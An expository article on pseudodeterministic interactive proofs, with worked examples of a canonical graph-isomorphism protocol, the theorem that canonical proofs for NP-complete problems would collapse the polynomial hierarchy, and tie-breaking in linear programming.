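Goldwasser and colleagues left open how many familiar problems these classes contain. For example, they asked whether a prover can convince a verifier of one particular Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and many have several. Goldwasser and colleagues also asked about primes. To prove that p is the smallest n-bit prime, the prover has to show that every smaller n-bit number is composite, and nobody has proved that there are few enough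 of these numbers to check one by one.

### Limited memory and randomized search

The class search-NL contains the search problems that a machine can solve by guessing, with only enough memory for a few counters and positions in the input. Its guesses are like messages from a prover, and different guesses can lead to different valid answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every problem in search-NL also has a machine of this kind that, whatever it guesses, either outputs the one canonical answer for its input or rejects.

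A typical problem is to find a path between two vertices of a network with one-way links. Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 2→5, 3→6, 4→6 and 5→6, and the task is to get from 1 to 6. A machine that guesses may return 1–3–6, 1–4–6 or 1–2–5–6. The canonical version first establishes that the shortest path has two links. It then checks the neighbours of 1 in order and moves to the first one with a link to 6. Vertex 2 has no such link but vertex 3 does, so the output is always 1–3–6.

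Passing over vertex 2 requires evidence that a path doesn't exist. Immerman and Szelepcsényi proved in the late 1980s that such machines can confirm when there is none. The machine first works out how many vertices lie within a given number of links from the start. It then guesses that many vertices one by one, in increasing order, along with a path to each. If the target is not among them, it is out of reach, because the count would reveal a missing vertex, just as the product 1001 would reveal a missing factor.

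Goldwasser and colleagues have a weaker result for search-BPP, the problems whose answers an efficient randomized algorithm can find and check. They give a psdMA protocol that works for infinitely many input lengths and whose verifier takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time. The prover sends the complete table of values of a function that is too hard for small circuits even to approximate. The prover can prove every entry, whether 0 or 1, so the verifier accepts only one table. The verifier then converts the table into a list of pseudorandom strings and outputs the first valid answer they yield, much as Oliveira and Santhanam's algorithm does for primes.

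This covers more than the algorithms without a prover do, because valid answers may be rare and the guarantee holds for every input of those lengths. In 2017, it was still an open question whether a polynomial-time verifier could do the same in a constant number of rounds. Few people seem to have worked on such proofs since then. Watson's August 2026 overview of pseudodeterminism lists only two papers on interactive proofs.

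### Two similar notions

Valiant and Vazirani asked in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) whether NP-complete problems are hard because the number of solutions varies from none to exponentially many. They showed that the problems stay hard, under randomized reductions, even when every input has at most one solution. Their method adds random conditions on a formula's variables that, with luck, leave exactly one solution. Each condition requires the sum of some of the bits to be odd, or to be even, and removes about half of the solutions.

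Which solution remains depends on the coins. With the answers 0110, 1001 and 1010, requiring the second bit to be 1 leaves only 0110, requiring the fourth bit to be 1 leaves only 1001, and requiring the first and third bits to have an even sum leaves only 1010. A prover that could choose the condition could therefore choose the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues instead ask whether a verifier can settle on one answer to the original formula while all the others remain valid.

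If the conditions could be chosen without randomness, the surviving solution would depend only on the formula, and a verifier could check it directly. Valiant and Vazirani's randomized method leaves exactly one solution with probability about 1/n for n variables. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues showed in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that an efficient method without randomness is unlikely to exist. Such a method, or one that succeeded with probability above 2/3, would imply that small circuits can solve every problem in NP.

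Reingold and colleagues introduced unambiguous interactive proofs, in which the protocol fixes the prover's messages as well as the verdict. If the prover deviates at any point, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the statement is true. The probability is over the coins that the verifier flips from that point on, so the guarantee holds whatever happened before.

A pseudodeterministic proof fixes the verifier's output but not the prover's message. In the factoring example, the prover can send 7, 11 and 13 in six different orders, and the verifier outputs 7 every time. The prover has about 2.6 bits of choice in the message and none in the answer. The proof becomes unambiguous if the verifier accepts the factors only in increasing order. But an unambiguous proof that 13 is a prime factor of 1001 doesn't give a canonical answer, because the prover could have proved the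 same about 11 instead.

Repetition also affects the two guarantees differently. Running a pseudodeterministic proof many times and taking the majority answer makes a wrong answer much less likely. But if an unambiguous proof is repeated a hundred times, a prover can deviate in just one copy, and that copy still passes with probability up to ε. Reingold and colleagues note that reducing ε takes work roughly exponential in the number of rounds.

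Unambiguous proofs help a verifier check many statements at once. The verifier sends the same random questions for all k statements, and the prover returns short checksums of its k replies. Because the correct replies are fixed, so are the correct checksums. A prover that lies about one statement must therefore change its replies about many others to make the checksums match, and the verifier can catch it by examining a few statements at random. The method by Reingold and colleagues required the parties to exchange at least k bits. Berger and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to a power of log k.

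A proof can have both properties. Suppose the prover sends 0110 and then uses the sumcheck protocol to show that no valid answer begins with 00. The claim is true, and the correct polynomial in every round is zero. If the prover sends 2x₃ − 1 instead, the verifier's first test passes, because the values at 0 and 1 add to 0. But 2r − 1 is zero for only one choice of r, so the prover has almost certainly turned a true claim into a false one, which the verifier will reject.

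## Worked protocol: one isomorphism between two graphs

In the constant-round protocol for graph isomorphism by Goldwasser and colleagues, the canonical answer is the lexicographically first isomorphism. The prover sends the symmetries of one graph and any isomorphism, and the verifier works out the canonical one by itself. This fails if the prover leaves out a symmetry, so the prover must also prove that none is missing, using an older protocol for proving that two graphs are not isomorphic.

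### Proving that two graphs differ

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published this proof in 1986. The verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, renames its vertices at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover must say which graph it came from.

Consider two graphs that each have four vertices and four edges: a square with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and a triangle with a tail, with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–1 and 3–4. Renaming the vertices in all 24 ways gives three different graphs from the square and twelve from the triangle with a tail. No graph is in both sets, so a prover that can recognise isomorphic graphs always answers correctly.

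Now take the two squares with eight isomorphisms between them, the cycle 1–2–3–4–1 (graph A) and the cycle 1–3–2–4–1 (graph B). Randomly renaming the vertices of either one gives the same three graphs, each with probability 1/3. If the prover receives the cycle 1–2–4–3–1, for example, eight renamings of A and eight of B produce it. The message contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* states the general guarantee that an honest prover always convinces the verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic, and a lying one succeeds with probability at most 1/2.

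Over k rounds with fresh coins in each, a lying prover succeeds with probability 2^(−k), which is below one in a million for k = 20. The verifier can also send all k shuffled graphs at once. If the two original graphs are isomorphic, the batch reveals nothing about the coins, so the prover still has to guess all k of them.

### Collecting every symmetry

A symmetry of a graph, or automorphism, is a renaming of its vertices that leaves its set of edges unchanged. Written as strings, the symmetries of A are the four rotations 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 and the four reflections 1432, 3214, 2143 and 4321. A list of all the symmetries can be too long to send, so the prover sends generators, a few symmetries that yield all the others when combined. For A, 2341 and 1432 generate all eight.

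The verifier can check each generator edge by edge. For instance, the string 2134 fails because it moves the edge 2–3 to 1–3, which is not an edge of A. A dishonest prover therefore cannot add a false symmetry, but it could still leave out a real one.

Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out with a reduction by Rudolf Mathon, which turns the search for all symmetries into comparisons between O(n⁴) pairs of graphs. The prover shows an isomorphism for every pair that has one and proves non-isomorphism for the rest. If the graphs may have coloured vertices, n(n − 1)/2 comparisons are enough. For every two vertices i < j, the verifier asks whether some symmetry keeps all the vertices before i in place and sends i to j. For A, there are six questions:

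| Vertices kept in place | Move | Prover's answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 2 | 2341 |
| none | 1 to 3 | 3412 |
| none | 1 to 4 | 4123 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | no such symmetry |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 1432 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 to 4 | no such symmetry |

Vertex 1 can go to four places and vertex 2 then to two, which accounts for all eight symmetries.

To test the claim that no symmetry keeps 1 in place and sends 2 to 3, the verifier makes two copies of A. It colours vertex 1 red in both copies, then colours vertex 2 blue in one and vertex 3 blue in the other. Such a symmetry exists exactly when the two copies are isomorphic with matching colours. The verifier secretly picks a copy, shuffles it and sends it with its colours. An honest prover can tell which copy it received, because an edge joins the red and blue vertices in only one copy.

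Suppose the prover instead tries to hide the reflection 1432. It then has to claim that no symmetry keeps 1 in place and sends 2 to 4. In both copies, an edge now joins the red and blue vertices, and each of them has one uncoloured neighbour. The copies look the same after shuffling, so the prover has to guess.

The parties can handle all the comparisons in parallel. The prover sends its symmetries and says where none exists, the verifier returns shuffled copies for each claim that none exists, and the prover identifies them. As with other parallel proofs, the other comparisons don't help the prover defend a false claim, so it succeeds in hiding a symmetry with probability at most 2^(−k).

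The messages are fairly small. For the earlier graph of ten separate squares, with vertices 1 to 4 in one square, 5 to 8 in the next and so on, the prover answers 220 of the 780 questions with a symmetry and must prove for the other 560 that none exists. With 20 rounds for each proof, the verifier sends 11,200 shuffled graphs of 780 bits each, or about 1.1 megabytes. The protocol removes the nearly 52 bits of choice that the prover would otherwise have.

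### From any isomorphism to the first one

The prover also sends any one of the eight isomorphisms from A to B. The verifier checks it, uses the symmetries of A to find the other seven, and takes the lexicographically first of the eight.

Larger graphs may have too many isomorphisms to list, so the verifier works through a chain of subgroups. The first contains all the symmetries of A, the second those that keep vertex 1 in place, the third those that keep vertices 1 and 2 in place, and so on until only 1234 remains. At each step, the verifier needs one symmetry for each place the next vertex can go. The table above contains these symmetries. If the prover has sent only generators, the verifier can compute the symmetries it needs in polynomial time, using a theorem of Schreier's to find generators for each smaller subgroup.

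Suppose the prover sends 2413, which takes vertex 1 to 2, vertex 2 to 4, vertex 3 to 1 and vertex 4 to 3. To combine it with a symmetry such as 3412, the verifier reads the digits of 2413 in positions 3, 4, 1 and 2. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. For vertex 1, it combines 2413 with 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 and gets 2413, 4132, 1324 and 3241. It keeps 1324, which sends vertex 1 to the lowest number.
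2. For vertex 2, it may use only symmetries that keep vertex 1 in place. Combining 1324 with 1234 and 1432 gives 1324 and 1423. It keeps 1324, because 3 is lower than 4.

Vertices 3 and 4 have nowhere else to go, so the output is 1324. The same two steps lead there from every starting point:

| Isomorphism sent | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1324 | 1324 | 1324 |
| 1423 | 1423 | 1324 |
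| 2314 | 1423 | 1324 |
| 2413 | 1324 | 1324 |
| 3142 | 1423 | 1324 |
| 3241 | 1324 | 1324 |
| 4132 | 1324 | 1324 |
| 4231 | 1423 | 1324 |

In each step, the verifier finds a minimum over all the isomorphisms still available. It first uses the symmetries of A to find the lowest number to which any isomorphism sends vertex 1. That number depends only on A and B. The isomorphisms that send vertex 1 to that number differ exactly by the symmetries that keep vertex 1 in place, so the verifier uses those symmetries to find the lowest possible number for vertex 2. It continues this way until every vertex has its number, which leaves only one isomorphism.

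The choice of symmetries doesn't change the final result either. The reflection 3214 also brings vertex 3 into position 1, so it could replace 3412. The first step would then turn 2413 into 1423 instead of 1324, and the second step would turn 1423 into 1324.

The order of the vertices affects the output, so the rule has to fix that order. If the verifier handled vertex 4 right after vertex 1, the output would be 1423. Starting with vertices 2 and 1 would give 3142, and starting with 3 and 4 would give 2413. The eight ways to start with two neighbouring vertices lead to the eight different isomorphisms, so a prover that could set the order would regain all three bits of choice.

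### What a missing symmetry gives back

Suppose the prover sent only the rotations of A and the verifier believed that A had no other symmetries. Step 1 would work as before, but step 2 would have no reflection to apply. The output would be 1324 if the prover started from 1324, 2413, 3241 or 4132, and 1423 if it started from any of the other four isomorphisms, so the prover could choose between two outputs. If it sent only 1234 and the half-turn 3412, it could choose among four, and if it sent only 1234, it could choose among all eight.

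In general, the number of possible outcomes is the true number of symmetries divided by the number the verifier knows. By Lagrange's theorem, an incomplete set of symmetries that is closed under combination contains at most half of them. So if the verifier misses any symmetry, the prover keeps at least one bit of choice. A verifier that skipped the non-isomorphism proofs would have no guarantee.

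### A version without symmetries

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a protocol in which the honest prover sends the first isomorphism in dictionary order. For each vertex, the prover proves that no isomorphism agrees with this one on all earlier vertices but maps the current vertex to a lower number.

For 1324, the only such claim left is that no isomorphism sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The verifier secretly picks A or B, leaves vertices 1 and 2 in place and shuffles the other two. A has an edge between 1 and 2 and B doesn't, so the prover can always tell which graph the verifier picked. A prover that sends 1423 must also show that no isomorphism sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 3. That claim is false, because 1324 is such an isomorphism, so the prover can only guess.

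This version needs no group theory, but the verifier will almost certainly reject if the prover sends 2413. In the version with symmetries, the verifier accepts 2413 and outputs 1324. Once it has all the symmetries of A, it can also turn any isomorphism from A to another graph into the first such isomorphism without further proofs.

### Why the verifier hides its coins

If the prover could see which graph the verifier had picked, it could name that graph every time, even when the two were isomorphic. It could then "prove" that A has no reflections and choose between 1324 and 1423. The protocol is therefore sound only if the verifier's coins stay secret until the prover has answered.

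In other proofs of non-isomorphism, the verifier keeps nothing secret from the prover. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, calls the existence of such proofs somewhat surprising. They use a counting method by Goldwasser and Sipser. If two graphs on n vertices have no symmetries, shuffling them can produce 2 × n! different graphs when they are not isomorphic, but only n! when they are. For graphs with symmetries, one can count pairs made up of a shuffled graph and one of its symmetries. The square and the triangle with a tail then give 24 + 24 = 48 pairs, and the two squares A and B give 24.

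The prover only has to show that the larger count is the true one. The verifier announces a random hash function, which assigns each item a scrambled value, and a random target value. The prover must produce an item with that value and show that it comes from one of the two graphs. The prover is more likely to succeed when there are more items. Making each item a list of five pairs instead of a single pair widens the gap between the two counts from a factor of 2 to a factor of 32. If the hash function has twice as many values as there are lists in the larger case, an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 3/8 and a liar with probability at most 1/64. Repeating the protocol makes the chance of error as small as desired.

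Seeing the hash function and the target doesn't help a dishonest prover, because in most attempts no suitable list exists. But the honest prover now has much more work to do. For graphs with 40 vertices, it has to find one list with the right hash value among about 10^241 lists.

### How strong the prover must be

If the verifier keeps its coins secret, the prover only needs to be able to solve graph isomorphism. It uses this ability to find the symmetries and the isomorphism, and to recognise which graph the verifier has shuffled. So a prover that can find some answer can also prove that an answer is canonical, with only polynomially more work.

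*Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) combines this observation with László Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism, which runs in quasipolynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. In the resulting protocol, the verifier runs in polynomial time and the prover in quasipolynomial time.

The prover's work became easier in November 2026, when Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that n^(O(log n)) steps are enough. The best earlier bound they compare with was exp(O((log n)³)). If we ignore the hidden constants and take logarithms to base 2, this lowers the bound for 1,024 vertices from 2^1,000 steps to 2^100. Their algorithm also returns one isomorphism and generators for all the symmetries, which the honest prover needs to begin. For graphs whose vertices all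 have at most d neighbours, the bound is n^(O(log d)), which is polynomial for any fixed d, so the verifier could handle graphs made of squares without a prover.

### Can the coins be public and the prover weak?

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a protocol can use public coins and also have a prover that needs only polynomial time and the ability to solve graph isomorphism. Their theorem that secret coins do not enlarge the class of solvable problems doesn't settle this, because it allows the prover unlimited power. In the hashing proof, a prover that could solve every NP problem would be strong enough, since it is easy to check whether a list has the right hash value, but it is unknown whether the weaker ability to solve graph isomorphism would be enough.

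Arnon and Rothblum's *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* came closest to an answer. It links the general question to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The honest prover in the hashing proof has to invert a function that maps the verifier's secret coins to a hash of the verifier's message. If one-way functions of a certain type do not exist, the prover can do this efficiently, and every constant-round proof with secret coins has a public-coin version whose prover needs only polynomially more time. But most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, so few researchers expect to use this result. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) proves a similar either-or statement for constant-round protocols.

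Arnon and Rothblum show that, if one-way functions exist, no method that uses the original proof as a black box can convert every private-coin proof into a public-coin one while keeping the prover efficient. Their result covers proofs whose honest prover runs in polynomial time and extends an earlier result by Salil Vadhan. The argument relies on a protocol specially built to be hard to convert, so graph non-isomorphism might still have its own public-coin proof with a weak prover.

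Arnon and Rothblum have another method that works whenever one can estimate how many of the verifier's coin sequences fit a partial exchange. It doesn't seem to help here. Applied directly to the shuffled graph, it would require counting the renamings that produce a graph beginning with a given pattern of edges. If the pattern is a set of vertices all joined to one another, deciding whether the count is zero means deciding whether the graph contains such a set of that size, which is an NP-complete problem. The method also uses more rounds as the messages get longer, so the protocol would no longer run in a constant number of rounds.

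As of December 2026, the question still appears to be open for graph isomorphism. A polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism would make it pointless, because the verifier could then find all the symmetries and the first isomorphism without the prover.

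## Why short proofs of one answer are unlikely for NP-complete problems

The constant-round proof for graph isomorphism works because a prover can show that two graphs differ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nothing similar is likely to exist for satisfiability or any other NP-complete problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Their theorem is this:

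*Suppose some NP-complete problem has a constant-round proof whose verifier, on every input that has a certificate, accepts one fixed certificate and no other. Then NP lies in coNP/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.*

### Advice and the hierarchy

The suffix "/poly" stands for advice, a string of polynomial length that an algorithm receives along with its input. The advice may be very hard to compute, but it must be the same for all inputs of a given length. If NP were contained in coNP/poly, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability that an efficient checker could verify using the advice for formulas of that length.

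The polynomial hierarchy sorts yes/no questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". A formula is satisfiable if there is an assignment that makes it true, so satisfiability is in NP, on the first level. Asking whether there is a circuit of at most 50 gates that agrees with a given circuit for every input belongs on the second level. A third-level question resembles asking whether the first player in a board game has a move such that, for every reply, there is a follow-up that wins. Each further turn adds a level. If the hierarchy collapsed to its third level, every question about a game with some fixed number of turns would have an equivalent question about a three-turn game.

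Most complexity theorists think that every level of the polynomial hierarchy is larger than the one below, but nobody has proved it. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy shrinks to P, so a proof that the hierarchy is infinite would also prove P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he doesn't expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime, by people or machines.

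In October 2026, AI systems refuted three beliefs of this kind. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability needs 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, and the other two were popular hypotheses about the exact running times of easier problems. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed all three. He gave two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had looked for an efficient algorithm for satisfiability and failed, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. He found the second reason more compelling, and the three refuted hypotheses lacked it. The belief that the hierarchy is infinite has some support of this second kind, because a collapse at one level would collapse every level above it.

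In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. No one should be more confident that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite than that P ≠ NP, because an infinite hierarchy implies P ≠ NP.

### One random string for every formula

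The proof of the theorem turns canonical proofs for satisfiable formulas into short proofs that other formulas are unsatisfiable. This is surprising because a verifier's rejection gives no information about the formula.

The first step removes the verifier's randomness. Any constant-round proof can be reduced to two messages, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. A random string is bad for a satisfiable formula if, with that string, the verifier rejects the honest prover or some reply leads it to output a second assignment. For formulas of 100 bits, running about 1,200 copies in parallel and taking the majority answer brings the probability that a random string is bad for any particular formula below 2^(−101). There are at most 2^100 such formulas, so the probability that a string is bad for at least one of them is below 1/2.

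At least half of all strings are therefore good for every formula of that length, so one of them can serve as advice. With that string fixed, the prover sends a single message, and the verifier outputs the canonical assignment or ⊥ whatever the message is. The theorem only needs a good string to exist, so nobody has to know how to find one.

### Picking one of two formulas

The second step builds a selector, a rule that takes two formulas and picks a satisfiable one if either is satisfiable. Alan Selman had introduced selectors for other purposes, as *Beautiful Structures* (2014) recounts.

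Given formulas x and y, the verifier sorts them in dictionary order and joins them with "or" into a single formula, with separate variables for each part. The prover supplies the canonical assignment for the joint formula. If this assignment satisfies the first part, the verifier picks the first formula, and otherwise it picks the second. If only one formula is satisfiable, the verifier picks that one. If both are, it could pick either, but it always picks the same one, because the assignment is fixed and sorting makes the original order of x and y irrelevant.

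With an ordinary proof, the prover could decide which of two satisfiable formulas the verifier picks by sending an assignment that satisfies only that formula. The canonical assignment removes this one bit of choice, and the rest of the argument depends on the prover not having it.

### A tournament of satisfiable formulas

Now treat each pair of satisfiable formulas of the same length as a match, which the picked formula wins. Suppose there were only seven such formulas, with these results:

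| Formula | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, E | D, F, G |
| B | C, D, F | A, E, G |
| C | D, E, G | A, B, F |
| D | A, E, F | B, C, G |
| E | B, F, G | A, C, D |
| F | A, C, G | B, D, E |
| G | A, B, D | C, E, F |

The aim is a short list such that every satisfiable formula is on the list or beats something on it. A loses to D, F and G, so putting A on the list covers those four formulas. Of the remaining three, B loses to E, so adding B covers both. Only C is left, so the list is A, B, C. Two formulas would not be enough in this tournament, because any two both beat some third formula. For example, A and B both beat C.

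The same procedure works for any number N of satisfiable formulas. Every match has one loser, so the average formula loses (N − 1)/2 matches, and at least one formula loses to half or more of its opponents. Adding that formula to the list covers at least half of the formulas. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) gives a maximum list length of log₂(N + 1), rounded down, and traces the argument to Ko's work in 1983. There are at most 2^100 satisfiable formulas of 100 bits, so a list of 100 formulas, or 10,000 bits, is enough.

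### Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable

Let H be an unsatisfiable formula of the same length. It loses every match against a formula on the list, because an assignment that satisfies "A or H" can only do so by satisfying A. Every satisfiable formula that is not on the list wins at least once:

| Formula | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | wins | loses | loses |
| E | loses | wins | loses |
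| F | wins | loses | wins |
| G | wins | wins | loses |
| H (unsatisfiable) | loses | loses | loses |

To prove that H is unsatisfiable, the prover sends one message for each formula on the list, and the verifier confirms that H loses all three matches. A dishonest prover who tries the same with D has to show that D loses to A. But the canonical assignment of "A or D" makes D the winner, and no message can make the verifier accept a different assignment. With an ordinary proof, the prover could pass D off as unsatisfiable, because A is satisfiable and the prover could send an assignment that satisfies A alone.

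The advice consists of the list and the good random string, both of polynomial length. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short proof that an efficient checker can verify with this advice, so NP lies in coNP/poly.

The collapse follows because a question can begin with "there is correct advice". Advice is correct if every formula of the given length has either a satisfying assignment or an accepted proof of unsatisfiability, and never both. The statement "there is correct advice" therefore has the form "there is, for every, there is", which is the third level. With the advice, a "for every" at the end of a longer question can be replaced by a "there is", which merges with the one before it. Repeating this shortens the question until it has the same three-part form.

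UMBC's *Homework 2* (2005) sets this collapse as an exercise and notes that, by contrast, the corresponding inclusion is true for exponential time. One way to prove this is to use the exact number of "yes" inputs of length n as the advice. An exponential-time checker can read that many inputs, each with its certificate, and conclude that any other input is a "no". A polynomial-time checker can't do this, because there may be as many as 2^n certificates. The tournament cuts the list to n formulas, but that requires canonical answers.

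### The one-message theorem of 1996

The selector and the tournament come from a theorem about proofs with one message and no coins. In *Computing Solutions Uniquely Collapses the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Hemaspaandra, Naik and colleagues (1996) proved that the hierarchy collapses to the class ZPP^NP if a machine that guesses can output a single satisfying assignment for each satisfiable formula, whatever it guesses. ZPP^NP contains the questions that a randomized algorithm can answer without error if it gets correct answers to NP questions. This class lies within the second level, so this collapse is stronger than the one for interactive proofs.

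The deeper collapse depends on advice that gives definite answers even when it is wrong. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain that a bare list of formulas doesn't guarantee this. A false list may contain an unsatisfiable formula, and if that formula is matched against another unsatisfiable one, neither wins and the checker can't decide. Attaching a satisfying assignment to every formula on the list lets the checker detect unsatisfiable entries. A list of satisfiable but badly chosen formulas may still produce wrong answers, but every match is decided. In the interactive version, the advice also contains a random string. A bad string can allow two winners in the same match, and the attached assignments don't prevent that, so this argument stops at the third level.

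Hemaspaandra and colleagues' proof uses the canonical answer only to choose between two formulas, so it also applies to a task that looks much easier. Given a pair of formulas, the prover must name a satisfiable one and give a satisfying assignment as evidence. The prover can choose between at most two names, which gives it at most one bit of freedom. A one-message proof that always removed this bit would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

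No unproved assumption is needed in a weaker model, where machines can guess but have only a stack for memory. *Not All Multi-Valued Partial CFL Functions Are Refined by Single-Valued Functions* (2016) proves that these machines compute some many-valued functions that no machine of the same kind can cut down to a single value per input.

### Allowing a few answers does not help much

One-message proofs that permit a short list of answers face the same obstacle as those that permit only one. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra report two theorems from the 1990s. The polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if one could always reduce k + 1 possible answers to k, for any fixed k. It would also collapse to that level if one could always reduce any number of answers to at most n^γ, where n is the input's length and γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 1/2 and inputs of 1,024 bits, that limit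 is 32 answers, so the prover could convey five bits by choosing among them.

The tournament argument has no known counterpart for these longer lists, and the proofs use other methods that give a weaker collapse. *Beautiful Structures* described strengthening this collapse as still open in 2014. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers only a single answer, so it doesn't rule out constant-round proofs with coins that leave the prover a choice of a few answers.

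A verifier can easily rule out some answers if it may leave some inputs with no output. Suppose the prover must send two different valid answers and the verifier outputs the later one in dictionary order. If the valid answers are 0110, 1001 and 1010, the output can be 1001 or 1010 but never 0110. Requiring all three answers leaves only 1010. But a formula with only one satisfying assignment would then have no output, so the proof would not be complete. To avoid this, the verifier would need to know how many valid answers each input has. If every input has exactly m, where m is known and of modest size, the prover can send them all and the verifier can output the first.

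### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't cover proofs with many rounds, such as the sumcheck protocol. The argument fails for these proofs at its first step, because turning the verifier's coins into advice would reveal the random numbers that a sumcheck verifier has to keep secret.

The theorem also doesn't rule out short proofs of one answer for NP problems that are probably not NP-complete, such as graph isomorphism, or for search problems in which every input has an answer, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Graph isomorphism has a constant-round proof of this kind, so by the theorem it can't be NP-complete unless the hierarchy collapses. Complexity theorists already knew this for other reasons.

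The argument doesn't apply to some families of formulas, because the selector has to join two formulas with "or" and get another formula in the same family. Formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment are an example, since joining two of them produces a formula with several. Any certificate for such a formula is already the canonical one.

The theorem also assumes a proof that works on every satisfiable formula. If a proof may fail on a small share of formulas, that share might include all the joint formulas that the matches need, and the tournament would have no reliable results. The argument therefore does not rule out proofs that fix one answer for typical formulas.

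The theorem limits only verifiers that run in polynomial time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and at most k variables per clause, for any fixed k, in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. A verifier with that much time needs no prover, because it can use the counts to find the first satisfying assignment one variable at a time. According to the same post, the algorithm gives no new results for other NP problems such as Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, because translating them into these formulas adds too many variables.

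## Checking the canonical answer faster than finding one

A prover can also save work for a verifier that could solve the problem alone. Suppose a computer has three lists of a million numbers each and needs one number from each list so that the three sum to zero. The textbook method takes about 10^12 steps. If an untrusted prover sends a triple, the computer can check the sum with two additions, but when several triples work, the prover chooses which one the computer gets. Removing that choice takes the computer about 10^9 steps, a thousandth as many as the textbook method.

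Goemans and colleagues call a pseudodeterministic proof doubly efficient if the verifier's time grows more slowly than T, the time needed to find an answer, and the honest prover's time is at most a fixed power of T. The prover and verifier may exchange only a constant number of messages.

General theorems cover many such problems. As Goemans and colleagues note, Reingold and colleagues gave constant-round proofs with a nearly linear-time verifier for every polynomial-time yes/no question that a program can decide with little memory. This result covers a brute-force search for the first triple, which uses hardly any memory. The specialised proofs below are much simpler. Each is a single message, and in most of them the prover does little more work than it needs to solve the problem.

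### Linear programming: one optimum out of endlessly many

A linear program is the problem of choosing several quantities, within given limits, to maximize their total value. It maximizes c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x lists the quantities, c lists the value of one unit of each, and each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, sets one limit.

The linear program that maximizes x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 has infinitely many optimal answers, because every point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the value 1. A prover that writes x₁ to ten decimal places can choose among about ten billion of them, so its choice can carry about 33 bits of information.

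To prove that an answer is optimal, the prover uses the dual program, which minimizes b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. One can read y as a price for each limit. For any x and y that satisfy their constraints,

c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b.

So no x can have a value above b·y. By the strong duality theorem, the best x and the best y reach the same value, so a prover can always certify an optimum by sending both. In the example, the dual program minimizes a single price y subject to y ≥ 1. The price y = 1 proves that no answer is worth more than 1, which certifies (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point between them equally well, so the prover still has its 33 bits.

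Goemans and colleagues remove the choice by adding tiny bonuses to the objective: ε for each unit of x₁, ε² for each unit of x₂, and so on. The example becomes

maximize (1 + ε)x₁ + (1 + ε²)x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

With ε = 0.01, the objective value is 1.01 at (1, 0), 1.00505 at the midpoint (½, ½), and 1.0001 at (0, 1), so only (1, 0) is now optimal. It is the lexicographically greatest of the original optima, meaning the one with the largest x₁ and, among any ties, the largest x₂. The dual constraints become y ≥ 1 + ε and y ≥ 1 + ε², so the smallest feasible y is 1 + ε, which equals the value of (1, 0). To get (0, 1) accepted, a prover would need y = 1.0001, which violates y ≥ 1.01. The verifier is deterministic and never accepts the wrong optimum.

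The bonuses must be too small to raise a worse answer above an optimal one. Consider maximizing x₁ + 11x₂ subject to x₁ + 10x₂ ≤ 10. The optimum is (0, 1), worth 11, while (10, 0) is worth 10. With ε = 0.2, the bonuses raise these values to 11.04 and 12, so (10, 0) incorrectly scores higher. With ε = 0.01, the values are 11.0001 and 10.1, so (0, 1) stays ahead.

Goemans and colleagues set ε = 2^(−3L−2), where L measures the size of the input. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and the coordinates of every corner are fractions with denominators below 2^L. The values of two corners are therefore either equal or more than 2^(−2L) apart, and all the bonuses together change the gap by less than half of that. The same calculation shows that the bonuses on later variables cannot outweigh a difference in an earlier one.

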